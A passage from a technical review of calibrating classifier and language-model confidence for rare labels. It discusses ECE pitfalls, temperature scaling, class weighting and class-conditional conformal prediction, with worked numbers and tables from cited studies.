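$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000}\,\bigl|0.001 - 0\bigr| = 0.001$$

When a model always gives a label zero confidence, the label's expected calibration error (ECE) equals its frequency, so rarer labels get better scores. For example, if 0.1% of cases are fires, a model that always gives "fire" zero confidence has an ECE of only 0.1% on that label, even though it misses every fire.

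Averaging the error over labels can still hide failures on rare ones. In MADE, 529 of the 1,154 labels have a frequency below 0.1%. If a model gave zero probability to all of them, its error on each would be below 0.1%, and these small values would pull the average down.

The measure from Henning and colleagues reveals false alarms because it gives half the weight to reports where the model assigns the label. But if the model never assigns the label, the measure uses only the other reports, and the error in the fire example is again 0.1%. In their hospital notes, many codes with 10 to 100 training examples had errors near zero, either because the codes were easy or because the model never predicted them. Positive-class ECE would reflect the ten missed fires, but not false alarms. A calibration score for a rare label therefore means little without the label's recall.

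Some studies put the predictions for all labels into the same bins, which can hide calibration errors on individual labels. Suppose a model gives each of two labels a confidence of 0.7 on 100 reports, and is right on 50 of them for one label and 90 for the other. It is right 70% of the time in the shared bin, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

### Scoring labels one at a time or in bands

Scoring each label separately prevents this cancellation but requires far more data. Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021) studied models that choose among hundreds of grammatical tags for each word in *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*. They assume each tag needs at least five bins of 200 predictions, or 1,000 in total. Scoring a tag that makes up 1% of cases would then take about 100,000 examples in total. By the same calculation, a label that appears in 0.01%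 of reports would need ten million reports, about 20 times as many as MADE contains.

Chance alone produces more calibration error when there are fewer cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a label a confidence of 0.7 on each of ten reports. The label should apply to seven of them, but it will often apply to six or eight, and the average gap between the confidence and the fraction of reports where the label applies is 0.11. With 200 reports, the average gap is about 0.026. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so these chance errors don't cancel out.

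Small samples can make a rare label's calibration look worse than it is, while many near-zero predictions can make it look better. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) found that rare species seemed better calibrated than common ones when scored separately, but that models tended to be overconfident when the rare species were pooled. According to the paper, small-sample bias may be the reason. Near-zero predictions could also explain the good separate scores.

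As a compromise, Kranzlein and colleagues pool labels of similar frequency, sorting the tags from most to least common and dividing them into five groups with roughly equal numbers of training examples. In MADE, the 181 extreme-tail labels together should have fewer than about 190 true cases in the 10,288 scored reports. If a model assigned these labels about as often as they occur, the whole group would not fill one bin of 200 positive predictions. At the same rate, all 118,177 test reports would give up to about 2,100 positive predictions, enough for ten bins, but running the model on all of them would cost more. Errors on different labels in the same group can also still cancel out.

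### Eight confidence values

Models also state only a few different confidence values, which hurt recall in Chegini and colleagues' safety tests. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, to classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%.

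Users had few confidence thresholds to choose from. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To get above 98%, a user had to move to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

Ties in confidence also affected which method seemed best. The study used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the accepted answers against the share rejected. If many answers have the same confidence, the curve has a gap that researchers must choose how to fill. Linear interpolation draws a straight line across it, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next threshold. The table gives averages over four text classification tasks with two to ten classes each. The first two result columns are for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, with ranks in brackets.

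| Signal | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | AUROC, reasoning off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement over four runs | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 0.573 → 0.622 |
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 0.661 → 0.659 |
| Stated confidence for the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 0.689 → 0.682 |
| Stated confidence, average of four runs | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 0.678 → 0.688 |
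| Answer-token confidence | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0.623 → 0.529 |

Agreement drops from first place to last because many of its scores are tied. Suppose all four runs agree on 80% of inputs, and 80% of those answers are right. These answers all have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Accuracy is set to 100% by convention once every answer has been rejected, so linear interpolation raises accuracy steadily from 80% to 100%, and the area under this part of the curve is 0.72. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at 80%, for an area of 0.64. This is correct, since rejecting some of the tied answers at random wouldn't make the rest more accurate.

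Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation for the whole curve. This is slightly too harsh in places, because a user can gain some accuracy by rejecting a random part of a tied low-confidence group. But when models answer without reasoning, agreement also ranks last on AUROC, which gives half credit for ties, so its poor result doesn't depend on the choice of interpolation.

The last column also reports a rare test of reasoning on ordinary text classification with a single model. Turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of answer-token confidence from 0.623 to 0.529, which is close to chance. This is what we would expect from implicit answer conditioning. Agreement became more informative with reasoning, whereas it had become less informative in Welch and colleagues' pet-breed test. Stated confidence hardly changed, and its five most common values still made up 89% of all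 answers.

A partial remedy is to use the probabilities of the digits the model could have written, much as Fan and colleagues averaged over possible scores. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630, and rejecting 28.1% of answers was then enough to reach 98% accuracy on the rest. The main benefit was a wider choice of thresholds, since average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The method also requires access to token probabilities, and the study reports no results for it with reasoning on.

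None of the four tasks has a long tail of rare labels. Ties in confidence would matter more for a label with only a dozen predictions, since half of them might share one value.

### One temperature for every label

If an office has labelled reports, it can correct confidence scores without retraining the model, unlike the reward methods that work during reinforcement learning. The simplest correction is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and turns it into a probability. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same number T. For a yes-or-no label, the corrected probability is:

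$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5. The office chooses the T that makes the known labels most probable on average. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The AUROC for that label doesn't change, because the order of the reports stays the same. With three or more competing labels, the order of the top confidences can shift slightly, because each depends on all the raw scores.

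A single T can't suit labels with very different frequencies. Suppose T = 2 is right for the common labels, but the model already gives a rare label its correct probability of 0.0001 on a typical report. Scaling raises this to about 0.01. Over 10,000 such reports, the predicted probabilities would add up to about 100 cases of the rare label instead of one. When each report has one label, a label with 10 cases in 10,000 supplies only 0.1% of the examples used to fit T, so the common labels largely determine its value.

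Research on image classification tried to fix this some years ago. Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, gave each class c its own temperature:

$$T_c = T + 0.1\,f_c$$

Here f_c is the class's frequency divided by that of the most common class. On a set of 100 image classes, where the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, ECE was 0.328 without correction, 0.037 with a single temperature and 0.028 with class temperatures. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the single temperature. The formula also does little for rare classes. With T at about 2.01, the most common class gets a temperature of 2.11 and the rarest gets 2.02. An error measure computed separately for each class fell only from 0.0047 to 0.0046.

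Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, borrow information from common classes. They describe each class by the average and spread of its images' internal features. For a rare class, they blend these figures with those of the common classes it most resembles. When the method fits the temperature T, it gives up to five times as much weight to images that are more typical of the blended class than of the original few examples. It still fits one temperature for all classes, so it can't correct two classes in opposite directions.

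Different models may well need different corrections. Before correction, the models in both image studies were more overconfident on common classes, whereas the bird-sound models leaned towards overconfidence on rare ones. Kranzlein and colleagues fit a separate correction to each frequency group, so they don't have to assume whether overconfidence is worse on common or rare labels. This method needs only confidence scores and known answers, so it could work with a reasoning model, but none of the studies of reasoning models discussed so far has tried it.

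### Why extra weight on rare labels distorts confidence

Giving rare labels more weight in training can help a model find them, but it also changes what the model's probabilities mean. If each true case of a label counts w times, a model that minimises the training loss turns a true probability p into:

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

One weighting scheme that Henning and colleagues tested would give a label with 10 cases in 10,000 a weight of 501. A report with a 10% chance of having that label would then get a confidence of 0.98. When they tested the scheme on news topics with BERT, a small language model from 2018, it raised the calibration error on rare topics from 8.3 to 20.4 percentage points. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with confidence, lowered the error to 6.3 points.

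*Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) found the opposite for anomaly detection in computer logs. Class weighting lowered the model's confidence in its wrong answers from 0.996 to 0.718, reduced ECE, and worked better than focal loss. If most of the errors were anomalies that the model confidently called normal, raising the probability of the rare class would make those errors less confident. The effect of weighting would then depend on whether a model mainly misses rare cases or raises false alarms.

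### Sets with a guaranteed chance of containing the right label

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The same idea limits false alarms in email classifiers.

The office takes n reports with known labels that the model did not train on. For each one, it computes how poorly the true label fits, for example as one minus the model's probability for it. It sorts these scores from low to high and uses the k-th as a threshold, where α is the accepted failure rate:

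$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

A new report's set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds if the new report comes from the same source as the calibration reports. It applies to the average over all reports, so a method can meet a 90% target even if its sets usually leave out the rare labels.

Conformal prediction by class repeats the calculation for each label, using only the reports that truly have it. This guarantees recall: on average, the label appears in the set for at least 90% of its true cases, even when a report has several labels.

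The difficulty is that k must not be larger than the number of cases. For a label with n cases, this requires:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

For a 90% guarantee, nine cases give k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the highest of the nine scores becomes the threshold. With eight cases, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. Eight cases are too few because a new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a one-in-nine chance of scoring higher than all eight, which is more than the 10% that the guarantee allows.

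| Guarantee | Cases needed per label | Reports needed at a frequency of 0.1% | Reports needed at 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 99,000 | 990,000 |

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that a label with too few cases has an infinite threshold and goes into every set. In MADE's validation set, an extreme-tail label should have at most seven cases. All 181 of these labels would then appear in the set for every report, which would satisfy the guarantee but make it worthless.

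The result can be unreliable even with just enough cases. The 90% is an average over many possible calibration samples, and an office has only one. With ten cases, the chance that actual coverage falls below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The threshold is also the highest of the ten scores, so one wrongly coded report could raise it and add the label to a large share of sets.

### The price of pooling

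Labels that share a threshold need fewer cases each, but the guarantee then applies only to the group as a whole. If an office pools 95 reports of short circuits with five of electrical arcing, it could miss all five arcing reports and five of the others and still cover 90%.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) measured this trade-off on photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a 90% coverage target.

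| Method | Average number of species in a set | Species covered at most half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, score adjusted for frequency | 2.57 | 180 |
| One threshold per species | 780 | 0 |

The middle method divides the model's probability for a species by the species' frequency. A species with a probability of 0.02 and a frequency of 0.0001 gets a score of 200, while one with a probability of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.3 gets 2. A rare species therefore enters the set if the photograph makes it much more likely than usual. This method adds one species per set and more than halves the number of badly covered species.

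The counts in the last column are rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test photographs. A species with one photograph has a measured coverage of either 0% or 100%, so even if its true coverage were 90%, it would count as badly covered one time in ten.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues group classes whose scores have a similar distribution and calculate a threshold for each group. This does not help the rarest labels, because a class needs at least nine cases to be placed in a group, and classes with fewer get the threshold for all classes pooled together.

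*Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) presents a method that guarantees a chosen level for the average of the classes' coverage rates, counting each class equally, as in macro F1. On 330 plant species with enough test photographs, a single threshold covered 90.1% of photographs, but its average coverage across species was 65.6% when the rarest tenth of species counted ten times as much as the others. The new method raised this weighted average to the 90% target. For an unweighted average of 95%, it needed prediction sets of 4.4 species, compared with 263 when using a separate threshold for each species.

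This works because a class with few calibration cases has little influence on the average. With 330 equally weighted species, a species with one case raises the required coverage by only 0.3 percentage points (1/330). Species with no cases are a bigger problem because the method has to treat them as never covered. If they carry more than 10% of the weight, a 90% guarantee again puts every species in every set. The user can reduce their weight, but the guarantee then depends less on how well they are covered. Even when the guarantee holds in full, it applies only to the average, so the sets can still miss a few labels almost every time.

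### Labels with no calibration cases at all

*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates a threshold for a class that has no calibration cases. An image classifier stores a list of weights for each class. If many other classes have similar weights, the model probably confuses the class with them, and the class needs a looser threshold. The method learns this relationship from classes with known thresholds and applies about a tenth of the predicted adjustment to the rest. Applying the full adjustment made coverage much worse for the worst-covered class.

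In a test on 300 ImageNet classes whose calibration cases had been deleted, the method raised coverage of the worst class by 5.8 percentage points at the same average set size (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). But these classes were not rare in training, so the model had learned their weights from plenty of images. Perturbing those weights by as much as the weights for truly rare plant species vary turned the gain into a loss of 1.4 points. The method can't be applied directly to a language model that writes codes as text, because such a model doesn't have a separate list of weights for each code.

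In the study, when a class had fewer than about 35 test cases, even thresholds chosen using the test answers showed no improvement in the worst class. In other studies too, a method could therefore work on rare labels without a test that small being able to show it. Collecting 35 cases of a label that appears in 0.01% of reports would take about 350,000 reports.

Conformal prediction also needs a score for every label, including those a reasoning model leaves out. It could use the share of runs that list the label, but suppose no run mentions arcing in a fifth of the reports that should have it. Those reports would score zero for arcing, the same as thousands of unrelated reports. Covering 90% of arcing cases would then require a threshold of zero, which would put arcing in every report's set, however many calibration cases the office had.
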